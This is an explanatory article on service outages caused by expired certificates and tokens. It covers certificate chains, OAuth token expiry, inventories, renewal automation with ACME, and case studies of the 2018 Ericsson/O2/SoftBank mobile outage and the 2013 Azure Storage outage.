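# Outages caused by expired certificates and tokens

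## How an expiry date stops a working system

A computer that accepts a network connection checks a credential (a certificate, token or key) to establish which machine is at the other end and what that machine may do. Most credentials have an expiry date. If nobody replaces a credential in time, the machines that check it start refusing it, and the service that depends on it stops even though its hardware is sound and its software has not changed. O2's mobile data network stopped this way in 2018, Microsoft Teams in 2020, and many services that relied on the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt in 2021.

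### What a certificate contains

A certificate is a signed file that ties a name, such as a website's domain, to a cryptographic key with a public half and a private half. The certificate contains the public half, and the owner keeps the private half secret and uses it to prove that the certificate is its own. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signature other computers accept, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (Fotouhi Tehrani, Osterweil and colleagues, 2024) explains that this check can run automatically for an ordinary website.

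*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) defines the certificate format that websites use. A certificate contains a serial number, the name of the certificate authority (CA), the owner's name and public key, and two dates, notBefore and notAfter. Most certificates also have extensions, which can, for example, limit how the key may be used. The CA signs all of this, so changing the expiry date invalidates the signature. Renewing a certificate therefore means obtaining a new one and installing it in place of the old one. If a certificate has no suitable expiry date, such as when it identifies a device for as long as the device exists, the CA sets notAfter to the last second of the year 9999.

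Each phone or laptop has a trust store, a list of root certificates that it accepts directly, because it could not store the key of every CA. A CA typically uses its root to sign intermediate certificates, which then sign the certificates in daily use. The sequence from a server's certificate up to a trusted root is called the chain.

### One connection, step by step

When a phone opens a bank's website, the connection uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The connection starts with a handshake, a short exchange of messages before any page loads.

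1. The server presents its certificate, normally together with the intermediate that signed it.
2. The phone looks for a chain from that certificate to a root in its trust store. If it finds none, it refuses the connection.
3. Starting from the root's public key, the phone works down the chain. For each certificate it checks that the signature matches the key above, that the issuer's name matches the name above, that the present time lies between the two dates, and that the CA has not cancelled the certificate.
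4. The phone checks that the last certificate names the site it asked for and that the server holds the matching private key.
5. If everything passes, encrypted traffic begins. A single failure anywhere ends the attempt.

Step 3 requires every certificate on the path to be in date, so a chain is valid only until the earliest expiry date in it. If a server's own certificate has sixty days left but the intermediate above it has three, the chain stops being valid in three days.

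The root is an exception. If the trust store holds it as a self-signed certificate, Cooper's procedure excludes it from the certification path and does not check its dates, though a program may add that check. One client can therefore accept a chain that another rejects on the same day.

In step 3, the phone takes the present time from its own clock. A device whose clock has slipped back ten years will reject a current certificate as not yet valid, and one whose clock runs slow will go on accepting an expired certificate. The check happens during the handshake, so a connection that was already open when the certificate expired can continue until something closes it. The refusals start with the next attempt to connect.

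### Access tokens and refresh tokens

A token is data that grants its holder access to a service, usually for a limited time. OAuth, a widely used framework for tokens, lets one application act on a person's account at another without learning the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2026), a working draft of the next version of OAuth, gives the example of a financial management service that reads a customer's transactions at a bank.

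The customer logs in at the bank and approves the access. The bank's authorisation server then issues an access token and, optionally, a refresh token. The financial service attaches the access token to each request, and the server that holds the transactions checks the token and responds. Once the access token expires, that server returns an error. The financial service then sends the refresh token to the authorisation server, receives a new access token and tries again, without the customer noticing.

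Access tokens are short-lived to limit the damage if one leaks. The authorisation server can state the lifetime in seconds, and the framework's example is 3600, or one hour. Manger (2018), in *RFC Errata*, reported that quite a few programs send this value as text instead of a number, probably because the original document printed it in quotation marks.

Refresh tokens used to last more or less indefinitely. Watson (2026) says in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, another working draft, that many servers now make them expire too. Two limits can apply: how long the user's approval lasts, and how long an application may hold a refresh token without using it. In Watson's example, the approval lasts ten days and the application must exchange its token at least every seven. If it does so on day 2, the new token lasts seven days, but if it waits until day 7, the new token lasts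 only three, because the approval runs out on day 10. An application that still has its first token on day 8 is refused, even though the user's approval has two days left.

After that refusal, the application can regain access only by asking the user to approve it again. This takes a few seconds if the user is looking at the screen. Watson expects the worst interruptions in applications that run in the background, such as a travel planner that reads an inbox, because nobody is present to log in.

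### Leases

A lease is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. Gray and Cheriton introduced the idea for shared files in *Leases* (1989). A workstation works faster if it keeps a local copy of a file, but the copy can become outdated if someone changes the original. Their file server therefore grants the workstation a lease along with the file, and until the lease expires, it lets no one change the file without the workstation's consent.

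If a lease lasts ten seconds, a workstation that rereads the file after five uses its own copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it must contact the server again. If an administrator installs a new version in the meantime, the server requests consent from every leaseholder. If a leaseholder has crashed or lost its network connection, the server waits for that lease to expire, which takes at most ten seconds, and then proceeds with the update.

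This works only if the two clocks roughly agree. If the holder's clock ran slow, the holder would keep using its copy after the lease had expired on the server. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the holder therefore uses a shorter term, subtracting from the server's term the time the grant took to arrive and be processed, and an allowance for clock error. If the result is zero or less, the holder can't use the lease.

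They also measured how much traffic short terms add. For a file that only one workstation used, a ten-second lease cut the checking messages to a tenth of the number needed if the workstation checked every time. Total traffic was 4.5 per cent higher than with a lease that never expired. Frequent expiry was a small burden in that system because renewal took a single automatic message. The burden is greater where renewal takes a purchase order and a maintenance window.

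### Why credentials expire at all

The plainest reason for certificates to expire is that private keys can be stolen. Anyone who copies a server's private key can impersonate the server until the certificate expires. Aas (2015), in *Why ninety-day lifetimes for certificates?*, defended the short lifetimes of Let's Encrypt certificates partly on the ground that they limit how long a stolen key, or a certificate that a CA issued by mistake, can do harm. Aas added that short lifetimes push people to automate renewal.

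A certificate also records facts that were true when it was issued but may since have changed. For example, a company that has sold its domain may still hold a valid certificate for it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), in which CAs and browser makers voted to cut the maximum lifetime of web certificates in stages from 398 days to 47, relied heavily on this argument. It also pointed out that when researchers find a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm, shorter lifetimes mean that the certificates using it expire sooner.

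In principle a CA could deal with all of this by revocation, which means cancelling a credential before its expiry date, but it is difficult to notify clients. In the older method, the CA publishes a signed list of cancelled serial numbers at intervals. Cooper noted that a cancellation may take an hour, a day or a week to reach a client, depending on how often the CA publishes the list, and *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) gives a day or a month as typical intervals. In the newer method, the client queries a server about one certificate and receives "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This is quicker, but every check requires a query to a third party, and sometimes the client gets no reply.

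What happens then depends on whether the program fails closed or fails open. A program fails closed if it stops when it cannot pass a check. The standard browsers in *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) did this when they refused every test site with a faulty certificate, including expired ones. A program fails open if it carries on anyway. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers do this when they cannot reach the server that answers revocation queries.

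A browser that rejects an expired certificate will often accept a revoked one. A thief who can interfere with the victim's network only has to block the revocation query. The rules also require CAs to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, but the CA/Browser Forum acknowledged that revocation does not consistently happen on schedule. By contrast, it called the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable". The expiry date is inside the certificate, so a client needs only a clock to enforce it.

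That reliability also causes the outages, because a date check rejects an expired certificate whether a thief is using it or an administrator forgot to renew it. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (Ukrop, Kraus and Matyas, 2020) observes that most faulty certificates have harmless causes. In the study, 75 people at an IT conference judged several faulty certificates, including one that had expired seven days earlier. Their trust in an expired certificate depended heavily on how long ago it had expired. People treat a week-old lapse as probable carelessness and are warier of older ones. The procedure in step 3 ignores how long ago a certificate expired, so one that is a minute out of date fails exactly as one that is ten years out of date does.

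### How expiry differs from other faults

Engineers usually fix an outage by finding what changed and undoing it, which doesn't work for expiry because nobody changed the system. Rolling back to last week's software restores last week's certificate, which has also expired. Ordinary tests give little warning because they still pass the day before expiry.

A certificate file includes its exact expiry time from the day it is issued, whereas an operator can only estimate the chance that a disk will fail this month. The hard part is knowing that the file exists. In O2's case, it was inside a supplier's software.

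Spare machines, the usual protection against failure, do not help either when they share a certificate. If two servers are each down one per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down together about 0.01 per cent of the time, and a third server makes a total failure rarer still. But if all of them use copies of one certificate, the chance that its expiry stops them together is the chance that someone misses the date, however many servers there are. A standby data centre with the same certificate fails too. Separate certificates with staggered dates would restore some of the protection, provided that they do not all depend on one intermediate certificate. When an intermediate expires, every certificate that depends on it alone fails at the same time, across companies that may have nothing else in common.

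### Not renewed, not deployed, not trusted

The simplest failure is that nobody obtained a replacement before the credential expired. The reminder may have gone to someone who had left, or automatic renewal may have been failing unnoticed for weeks. Repair then has to begin with getting a new credential, which is slow if the certificate authority must repeat its checks or the person authorized to request one is unavailable.

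In other cases, the credential has been renewed but some machines are still using the old one. Deployment, which means putting a renewed credential into use on every machine that needs it, is a separate job from renewal. A web server may read its certificate only at start-up and keep presenting the old one from memory after the new one is on its disk. Monitoring that inspects the file on disk will not detect this. Or the new file may reach only nine servers out of ten, so roughly one connection in ten fails, which looks more like an unreliable network than an expired certificate. To catch either problem, the operator has to connect to each server from outside and read the date on the certificate it presents.

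A credential can also be new, in date and in use everywhere, and still be rejected because the other side does not trust it. The new certificate may chain to a root that older phones lack in their trust stores, or the server may not send the new intermediate, so some clients cannot complete the chain. Tokens can fail in a similar way if the authorisation server starts signing with a new key before the servers that check its tokens have received that key. The operator's own laptop, with its up-to-date trust store, may connect normally while customers cannot. The operator can fix a missing intermediate but usually not a missing root, because somebody else controls the trust store that needs the update.

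## Finding every expiry date, including those inside suppliers' software

An operator can renew only the credentials it knows about, so it first needs an inventory of everything that expires. Each entry should give the credential's expiry date, the machines that use it, the person who can replace it and the service that stops if nobody does. For a certificate, that date should be the earliest in its chain. In its *Network and service resilience guidance for communication providers*, first issued in 2024, the British telecoms regulator Ofcom expects network operators to keep an accurate record of their physical and logical assets, with a map showing which services depend on which. That map should include credentials.

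### Credentials the operator can look for itself

Most inventories start with a network scan. A program connects to every address and port the organisation owns, begins a TLS handshake and records the expiry date of each certificate it receives. This also reveals when someone has renewed a certificate but not installed the new one, because the server still presents the old one. The scan misses machines that are switched off or behind a firewall. Where one address hosts many websites, the server chooses a certificate based on the name the client requests, so a scan that gives no name finds only the default. A scan also misses the separate certificates that many machines use for connections they open themselves, such as to a bank's payment interface, because it collects only what machines present when something connects to them.

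Public certificate logs list nearly every certificate that CAs issue for public websites, because Chrome and Safari refuse web certificates that are missing from them, under a scheme called Certificate Transparency. Anyone can search the logs by domain, so an operations team may discover a campaign site that an agency set up in the company's name three years ago. The logs don't show where a certificate is installed or whether anyone still uses it. A server that renews a 90-day certificate every 60 days adds about six entries a year, and most entries close to expiry are for certificates it has already replaced. Certificates from a company's own private CA, which are common inside data centres and mobile networks, normally don't appear in the logs.

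Cloud providers offer key stores, which hold certificates and keys for a customer's applications, and a script can list the contents and their expiry dates in minutes. The script covers only the accounts it can log in to, so it misses any account a developer opened with a personal card. If someone exported a copy of a certificate to another machine, the store may renew the original while the copy expires. Some stores renew the certificates they issued but not those a customer uploaded from another CA, and the two kinds look much alike in a list.

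Other certificates are inside source code, container images and firmware, the software built into a device. A certificate in text form starts with a fixed line that any search tool can find. One in binary form has a recognisable byte pattern, though other data can match it by accident. Firmware has to be unpacked before it can be searched, and the search won't work if the image is encrypted. A match also doesn't prove that the certificate is in use, because large code bases contain many old test certificates.

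Expiry dates are harder to find for application secrets, the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to log in to one another. Some tokens contain a readable expiry time, but many are random strings, so the operator must ask the issuing service for the date or record it on the day of issue. A refresh token with an idle limit, like the seven days in Watson's example, has no fixed expiry date because the limit restarts each time the application exchanges the token. The inventory therefore needs the limit and the date of last use. A job that runs monthly will lose access between runs if its token has a seven-day limit.

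Comparing two lists gives a rough estimate of how many certificates are still missing. Suppose a scan finds 400 certificates, a search of code and images finds 100, and 80 appear in both. If the two methods work independently, the scan has found 80 per cent of the second list and so probably about 80 per cent of all certificates, which suggests a total of 500. The two lists together contain 420, so about 80 are still unknown. The real number is likely to be higher, because a certificate that one method misses tends to be missed by the other too. Both methods may be unable to detect a certificate inside a supplier's product, in which case the estimate doesn't include it.

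### The Ericsson certificate

On 6 December 2018, an expired certificate inside a supplier's software stopped mobile data in Britain and Japan at the same time. The software was the SGSN-MME (Serving GPRS Support Node – Mobility Management Entity), which the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson sold to mobile operators. It runs in the core of a mobile network, where it tracks each phone's location, checks that the phone may connect and sets up its data connection. The SGSN half does this for 2G and 3G, and the MME half does it for 4G. Without this software, a phone can have full signal but no data.

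Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the decision that closed its investigation, gives the British timeline. The certificate expired at 04:30, the software failed, and O2 lost data on its 2G, 3G and 4G networks. O2's major incident team was at work by 04:50, but finding a fix took around 12 hours. O2 had restored 2G and 3G data by 21:30, began restoring 4G at 23:30 and finished at 03:12 the next morning, almost 23 hours after the failure. It restored data in stages to avoid overloading the network, and some calls and texts were disrupted in the meantime.

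The outage hit all 25 million of O2's direct customers and the customers of other operators that use its network. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* put the total at around 32 million. Computer Weekly's *O2 outage highlights importance of software certificate audits* listed Transport for London and several NHS trusts among the affected organisations.

The certificate expired at 13:30 Japan time. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that the company's 4G outage began at 13:39 and was fully resolved at 18:04, and that the same software failed simultaneously at operators in 11 countries. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted about 30.6 million affected lines over the 4 hours and 25 minutes. Phones that had lost 4G switched to SoftBank's 3G network and congested it. QR-code payments and delivery services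 that relied on SoftBank phones broke down, and customers crowded the company's shops.

SoftBank explained the failure in slides for a ministry committee. The machine running the software, which SoftBank called the exchange, monitored its own health over an encrypted TLS connection. When the certificate expired, that connection failed and the monitoring stopped. The software treated this as a system fault and restarted the exchange. SoftBank had centres in eastern and western Japan, each able to back up the other, but every exchange in both ran the same version of the software.

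Alarms were coming from base stations and other surrounding equipment as well as the exchanges, and the engineers began with the transmission links that the two centres shared. By 15:04 they had disconnected some of that equipment, with no effect, and they did not identify the exchanges as the cause until 15:54. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *電気通信事故検証会議（第６回） 議事要旨* (2019), the minutes of its accident review panel, SoftBank said that the exchanges were lower on its list of possible causes because the team started with work carried out that day. Checking recent work first makes sense for most faults, but it is not the right order when something has expired.

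At 16:22 SoftBank began loading an older version of the software onto every exchange. This fixed the problem because the older version contained no certificate. SoftBank had that version available because it routinely kept several past versions on a backup server. Service returned in western Japan at 17:35 and across the whole country at 18:04.

That was 09:04 in Britain, where O2 and Ericsson did not find a fix until about 16:30. Ofcom does not describe the fix or record whether O2 had an older version to return to, so the gap does not prove that O2 was slow. It is still a good reason to ask a supplier, early in an outage, which other customers have recovered and how.

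On 23 January 2019, within seven weeks of the outage, SoftBank's regulator, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gave the company a stern warning in a letter, *電気通信事故に関する適切な対応及び報告について（指導）* (2019), and noted that this was its third serious accident of 2018. The ministry told SoftBank to settle who decides what during an outage, to check its lines of contact with suppliers in normal times, to give customers more specific information and to explain the failure to Japan's other mobile operators. Reports were due by the end of February and the end of March.

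The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a fuller review in August 2019, which found that only a subcontractor of the equipment maker had been able to view the certificate. Neither SoftBank nor the maker could see it.

### Why Ofcom found no breach

The Communications Act 2003 required O2 to take all appropriate steps to protect, so far as possible, the availability of its network. Ofcom concluded that O2 had done so. O2's contract with Ericsson set conditions for testing and accepting the software, its test procedures were robust, and named people were responsible for identifying risks. The developers had hardcoded the certificate, meaning they wrote it into the program itself, and nobody had told O2 it was there. O2's acceptance tests were not designed to find this kind of error in a supplier's development process. Ofcom did not think further precautions would have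 been "technically and/or commercially feasible" before the incident.

In the same decision, Ofcom repeats its rule that a communications provider "cannot contract out of its statutory obligations" and must check its suppliers' work continuously and rigorously. The finding is compatible with this rule because the law requires appropriate steps, not unbroken service. O2 kept its duty when it outsourced the work, and Ofcom measured its efforts against the state of the art in the industry.

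The finding looks fair by that measure. SoftBank ran the new version alongside the old one from 14 March to 26 April 2018 and saw it work normally. After the outage, the Japanese ministry checked the country's three big mobile operators and found that all of them tested carefully in several stages. It also found that they urgently needed a way to manage certificates they could not see.

The remark about feasibility is harder to accept. On 10 December 2018, four days after the outage, SoftBank began requiring laboratory tests of software with the date set in the future. Such tests take time and a laboratory, but no new technology. Ofcom was judging what O2 could have known beforehand, and hindsight makes the test look more obvious than it was. Even so, if an operator can be excused because its supplier didn't tell it about a fault, the rule on outsourcing is weakest for the faults that customers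 have no other protection against. The duty also applied only to network providers, not to their suppliers, so nobody was in breach.

An operator could hardly rely on the same defence today, because Ofcom used the decision to set out what it would expect in future. Providers must be able to show that they approached their suppliers and obtained specific assurances:

- The supplier has suitable policies for implementing and managing certificates.
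- For critical software, someone monitors compliance with those policies throughout development.
- The supplier documents any exceptions, and people at the appropriate level review them.
- Careful testing has covered the risk that a certificate could make the network unavailable.

Ofcom also expects providers to have enough contractual control over suppliers, check their work continuously, and have staff with the technical ability to understand the risks. Its assurance scheme, launched in February 2019, now includes questions about how providers use certificates and manage their expiry. Ofcom has since changed its general resilience guidance, but the June 2026 revision dealt mainly with backup power for mobile masts, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026).

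### What to ask a supplier for

On 18 July 2019, Japan's ministry added more concrete rules to the safety and reliability standards it recommends to telecoms operators. When an operator orders important software, such as the software that controls an exchange, the contract should state that the supplier will not hardcode certificates, so that the operator can look up the expiry dates at any time. The operator should manage those dates itself or through its contract with the supplier, and keep several older versions of the software for recovery.

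A useful written assurance would list every certificate and token in the product, with its expiry date, what stops when it expires and how the customer can replace it. The supplier should issue a new list with each release. The earlier version of the software SoftBank used had no certificate but the next one did, so an accurate assurance about the earlier version would not have helped nine months later.

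Limoncelli (2018), in *Was the root cause of the O2 outage really an expired certificate?*, objects to naming the certificate as the single cause and lists other failures that could have contributed. The supplier's contract should cover two of them: the supplier did not document all the periodic maintenance its product needs, and the software did not log certificates that were about to expire. A log warning 60 days before expiry would help even an operator that didn't know the certificate existed, provided somebody reads the log.

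Some expiry dates depend on when the customer installed the system, so the supplier's manual cannot list them. According to Avaya's *Certificate Maintenance*, the default identity certificates in its IP Office telephone system expire seven years after installation, and the root certificate expires after ten. If a company installed the system in March 2020 and kept the defaults, its identity certificates will expire in March 2027, and the engineer who installed it may well have left by then.

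A ban on certificates that customers cannot change needs an exception for factory-installed certificates that identify a device. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) proposed that certificates in products carrying its security label should be renewable. One respondent, quoted in IPA's *★3セキュリティ要件・適合基準案に対する意見公募手続きの結果について*, replied that a standard for device identity requires the factory-installed certificate to be unalterable. That certificate should be used only for the first secure connection, after which the customer installs another. The inventory should record which of the two certificates a device is using.

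Written assurances fail when the supplier doesn't know the answer. If O2 had asked Ericsson in 2017 whether the product contained hidden certificates, Ericsson could well have honestly said no, because only a subcontractor could see this one. The question has to reach every supplier in the chain, and each has a reason not to pursue it. An independent report published by the UK government found that some telecoms providers may trust their suppliers' security too much, and that several large and medium-sized providers consider it uneconomic or impractical to run meaningful security tests before signing a contract.

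A misunderstanding between a company and its supplier can contribute to an outage even when they have been through one before. In November 2023, SoftBank's fixed-line telephone service failed for a total of 17 hours and 38 minutes, leaving up to 214,000 users unable to make calls, including emergency calls. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *電気通信事故に関する適切な対応について（指導）* (2023) attributes part of the failure to a misunderstanding between SoftBank and its equipment supplier, as a result of which nobody ran the necessary tests beforehand.

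### Running the software with the clock set forward

An operator can test for a hidden expiry date without knowing that the certificate exists. It runs the software in a laboratory, sets the clock to a future date and checks whether anything stops working. SoftBank now does this for all new equipment and software. A version of this test would have caught the Ericsson fault.

1. Build a copy of the live system with the same software version, the same features switched on and the same neighbouring databases. Give it its own time server and keep it apart from the live network, so that the false date cannot leak out.
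2. Replace every certificate already in the inventory with a laboratory one that is valid for the whole test period. Otherwise those certificates expire first and hide the unknown one.
3. Set all the clocks to the last day on which the equipment is due to be in service, the date that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications suggests, and restart everything, so that every connection begins with a fresh handshake.
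4. Register simulated phones, move them between areas and open data connections. Watch for restarts and for failed connections in the logs.
5. Continue for longer than the slowest routine task takes to come round. SoftBank's exchanges failed nine minutes after the certificate expired, so a five-minute test might have passed.

With the monitoring function switched on, the encrypted connection should fail in the laboratory as it did on 6 December, and the exchange should restart. SoftBank had installed the faulty version 267 days before the expiry, so a test set one year ahead would have reached it.

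If a test at the end of a ten-year service life fails, something expires within those 3,650 days. To find the date, the tester can go back to a fresh copy and try the five-year point, then keep halving the interval that must contain the expiry. Twelve such runs are enough to find the day, because twelve halvings can separate 4,096 possibilities. This works because an expired certificate stays expired. It finds only the earliest expiry, so after correcting that one, the tester has to test the ten-year point again in case something else expires later.

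Setting the clock forward in a laboratory tests only what is running there. When the review panel asked what the Ericsson certificate was for, SoftBank answered that it came with an extension made at another party's request. Such functions are easy to leave out of a test system because the operator never ordered them. An expired certificate on a standby link causes no visible trouble until the main link fails, so the tester should also force a switch to the standby equipment while the clock is set forward.

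Outside services, such as a bank or a roaming partner, will not move their clocks forward for the test, so a test machine with its clock set to 2031 will reject their certificates as expired. The tester usually replaces these services with simulators, which prevents the false alarms but also removes the real certificates from the test. The operator still has to get those certificates' expiry dates from the partner.

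One member of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' review panel remarked that software could contain a fault that appears only on a particular date, such as Christmas, and that there would be no practical way to check for it. A test on the last day of service would miss such a fault, and so would the halving method, which relies on failures being permanent. The ministry's review suggests testing particular dates where possible, such as those with leap seconds, the occasional one-second corrections to world time.

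Each pass also applies to only one version and one set of features, so an operator that installs new software every nine months has to repeat the test each time. A customer of a hosted service can't set the clock itself, but it can ask the supplier to run the test on each release and show the date used, the features switched on and the result.

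## Renewing in time and putting the new credential into use

Before a credential in the inventory expires, the operator has to replace it on every machine that uses it. Putting the replacement into use often takes longer than obtaining it. When Microsoft's Azure Storage service failed in 2013, the new certificates had been in the company's certificate store for 46 days. When Microsoft Teams failed in 2020, engineers found the cause in 12 minutes, but the repair continued for nearly five hours after they had deployed a new certificate.

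### The procedure

1. Name a team as owner, with one person responsible and a deputy. Send notices to whoever is on call, because nobody reads a personal mailbox after its owner leaves.
2. Renew automatically once about two thirds of the lifetime has passed, and keep retrying if the attempt fails. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) recommends this fraction instead of a fixed number of days.
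3. Deploy the new certificate, with its private key and intermediates, to one machine first and then to the rest.
4. Reload every program that uses it. Many web servers can reread a certificate without dropping connections. A program that reads it only at start-up needs a restart, which the operator can do one machine at a time.
5. Connect to each machine from outside and compare the serial number of the certificate it presents with that of the new one. Use each machine's own address, because a load balancer, which shares out connections among servers, could send every test to the same healthy machine.
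6. Alert the owner when a renewal attempt fails and, separately, when any certificate in use is close to expiry.

The old certificate normally stays valid while operators install the new one, so the machines do not all have to switch at once. If the new certificate causes trouble on the first machine, the operator can restore the old one and investigate. A partner that accepts only its stored copy of the certificate needs the new one before the switch.

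The two alerts in step 6 catch different faults. The renewal program sends an alert on the first day a renewal fails, but it can't send one if the machine it runs on is switched off. A separate monitor that reads the dates on the certificates in use will still detect the problem, though later.

Alerts that fire once a year get little testing. After the Azure outage, a blog post on Microsoft's site suggested using certificates that last only a month or two during development. The team then gets used to expiry, and the alerts fire regularly at a stage when missing one does little harm.

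Tokens need the same margin. A program with a one-hour access token can fetch the next one after 40 minutes. If a refresh token has a seven-day idle limit, exchanging it every day leaves six days to repair a failed exchange. The program also has to ask the user for a new approval before the old one expires.

### Automatic issuance with ACME

ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment) is a protocol that lets a program obtain a certificate from a CA without human help. The operator runs the program, called the client. For a site named shop.example, the exchange works as follows:

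1. On first use, the client creates an account key and registers it with the CA. It signs all its later requests with this key.
2. The client orders a certificate for shop.example.
3. The CA replies with a challenge that contains a random value. The client has to publish a response based on that value, either at a set address on the website or in the domain's records in DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses.
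4. The CA looks up the response. If it is correct, the CA accepts that the client controls the name.
5. The client creates a new key pair and sends the CA the public half in a signed request.
6. The CA signs the certificate, and the client downloads it together with the intermediate.

To renew a certificate, an ACME client repeats every step except registration, which leaves the new certificate on one machine. ACME does not copy it to other machines or reload any program, but many clients can run a script to do this after each renewal. Let's Encrypt advises subscribers to automate deployment and reloading too, and to add alerts for failed renewals.

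The challenge depends on systems that other teams change. A new firewall rule may block the CA's lookup, or a website redesign may remove the address where the client publishes its response. A client that answers the challenge through DNS needs a password or token for the DNS provider, which may also expire. That credential belongs in the inventory because every renewal that depends on it will fail once it expires.

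A test renewal can succeed even when the challenge is broken. Let's Encrypt has let clients reuse a successful challenge for 30 days, so a second renewal within that time may not involve a new challenge. It is cutting this period to 10 days, and to seven hours in 2028. Until then, an operator that has just changed its firewall should make sure its test includes a new challenge. Let's Encrypt runs a separate staging service for such tests.

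ACME Renewal Information (ARI) is an extension that lets the CA choose the renewal time. The client queries the CA about each certificate at intervals, for example every six hours. The CA replies with a start and an end time, and the client renews at a random moment between them. This spreads the work, so a million certificates issued on the same day don't all come up for renewal in the same minute.

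ARI also helps when a CA has to cancel certificates early. Suppose a CA discovers, ten days after issuing a batch of 90-day certificates, that it made an error and must revoke them within 24 hours. It moves the renewal window to the present, and clients that query every six hours all start renewing within six hours. A client with a fixed schedule would wait until day 60 and present a revoked certificate in the meantime. A client that uses ARI still needs a fallback rule, such as renewing after two thirds of the lifetime, for times when it can't reach the CA.

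Fixed renewal schedules also break when certificate lifetimes change. Let's Encrypt will cut its default lifetime from 90 to 64 days on 10 February 2027, and expects subscribers with automatic renewal and ACME Renewal Information (ARI) to need no changes. A script that renews on day 60 leaves 30 days to spare with a 90-day certificate but only four with a 64-day one, and it would run 15 days after a 45-day certificate expired. Let's Encrypt suggests searching scheduled jobs, scripts and written instructions for the numbers 60, 80 and 83.

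### Renewal slack

Renewal slack is the time between the first attempt to renew a credential and its expiry. If the first attempt comes two thirds of the way through the credential's lifetime, the slack is the remaining third. That is 30 days for a 90-day certificate, about 21 for a 64-day one, 15 for a 45-day one and 2 for a 6-day one. Let's Encrypt has issued or announced all four lifetimes.

The slack between the first failed renewal attempt and the certificate's expiry has to be long enough for someone to notice the failure, find the cause, repair it, renew the certificate and put the new one into use.

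If a fault blocks renewal for longer than L/3, where L is the certificate's lifetime, whether the certificate expires depends on how old it was when the fault began. As long as renewals run on schedule, a certificate always has between L/3 and L left, and at a random moment every value in that range is equally likely. A fault that blocks renewal for D days, where D is between L/3 and L, therefore causes an expiry with probability (D − L/3) ÷ (2L/3). If D is longer than L, the certificate is certain to expire.

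If a firewall change blocks the challenge from six on a Friday evening until someone corrects it at noon on Monday, the fault lasts 2.75 days. The probability that a 6-day certificate expires during the fault is (2.75 − 2) ÷ 4, or about 19 per cent. For the three longer lifetimes it is zero. The table gives the same calculation for other faults, with durations chosen as examples.

| What blocks renewal | Duration | 90-day certificate | 64-day | 45-day | 6-day |
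|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CA is out of service | 1 day | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A firewall change on Friday evening | 2.75 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| The DNS provider takes a week to replace a lapsed token | 7 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The only person who receives the alerts is on leave | 18 days | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| A year-end freeze on all changes | 28 days | 0% | 16% | 43% | 100% |

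For a company with hundreds of certificates on staggered dates, the percentages are also roughly the share that would expire. The table assumes that new certificates go into use as soon as the fault ends. If deployment takes another five days, the operator has to add five days to each duration.

Retries get past short faults if the client retries often enough. A daily job can try about 30 times between a 90-day certificate's renewal date and its expiry, but only about twice for a 6-day certificate, which therefore needs a job that runs every hour or so. Longer faults usually need a person to fix them, and two days is not enough to cover an ordinary weekend. Six-day certificates are therefore suitable only where someone is on call at weekends or the client can switch to a second CA. A second CA does not help if the fault is in the operator's own firewall or DNS.

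### Azure Storage in February 2013

Renewing a credential early helps only if someone puts the new one into use before the old one expires. At 12:29 Pacific time on 22 February 2013, Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service, began refusing encrypted connections in every region. Microsoft (2013) confirmed in its root cause analysis that the storage team had renewed the certificates in time but had not deployed them.

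The service used the same three certificates in all regions, one for each main type of storage. They expired within three minutes of one another. Microsoft kept its certificates in an internal system called the Secret Store, which scanned them weekly and warned the owning team from 180 days before expiry. The team then obtained a new certificate, included it in the next release of its software and updated the Secret Store. Teams across Azure did this hundreds of times a month.

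The storage team updated its three certificates in the Secret Store on 7 January and put them into a future release. It did not mark the release as containing certificates, so higher-priority releases went first. The warnings had stopped because the Secret Store held the new certificates, although the old ones were still on the storage machines. The team had 46 days to deploy the new certificates, more than the renewal slack of any of the four lifetimes above.

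Microsoft detected the failure at 12:44 and identified the expired certificates as the cause, but it could not simply copy the new files onto the machines because a program called the Fabric Controller continually returned each machine to its recorded configuration. Engineers needed until 18:22 to develop and test a method that worked, correcting several faults in it along the way. They started with one data centre in the western United States at 19:20, had it working by 20:50 and finished the rest of the world at 22:45. Microsoft declared the service healthy at 00:09, 11 hours and 40 minutes after the first expiry.

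A full software update then ran from 23:00 until 19:59 the next day to correct the recorded configuration as well. Microsoft deliberately deploys such updates slowly, in groups of machines, so that customers notice nothing. Even if someone had spotted the problem on the morning of 22 February, the ordinary release process would have been too slow, and the emergency method did not yet exist.

Unencrypted connections worked throughout, and some customers switched to them until the repair was complete, but others could not. Team Foundation Service, which hosted source code for software developers, kept its files in Azure Storage and accessed them over encrypted connections. According to Microsoft's *Bad day*, the service was mostly down for about nine hours, and its staff looked for a workaround but found none.

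Microsoft promised to monitor the certificates on its live machines as well as those in the Secret Store. It also promised to automate the tracking of releases that contain certificates, rehearse an emergency method for replacing them, and look for ways to give regions separate certificates with different expiry dates. Monitoring the live machines would probably have prevented the outage, because a check of any storage machine after 7 January would have shown the old expiry date.

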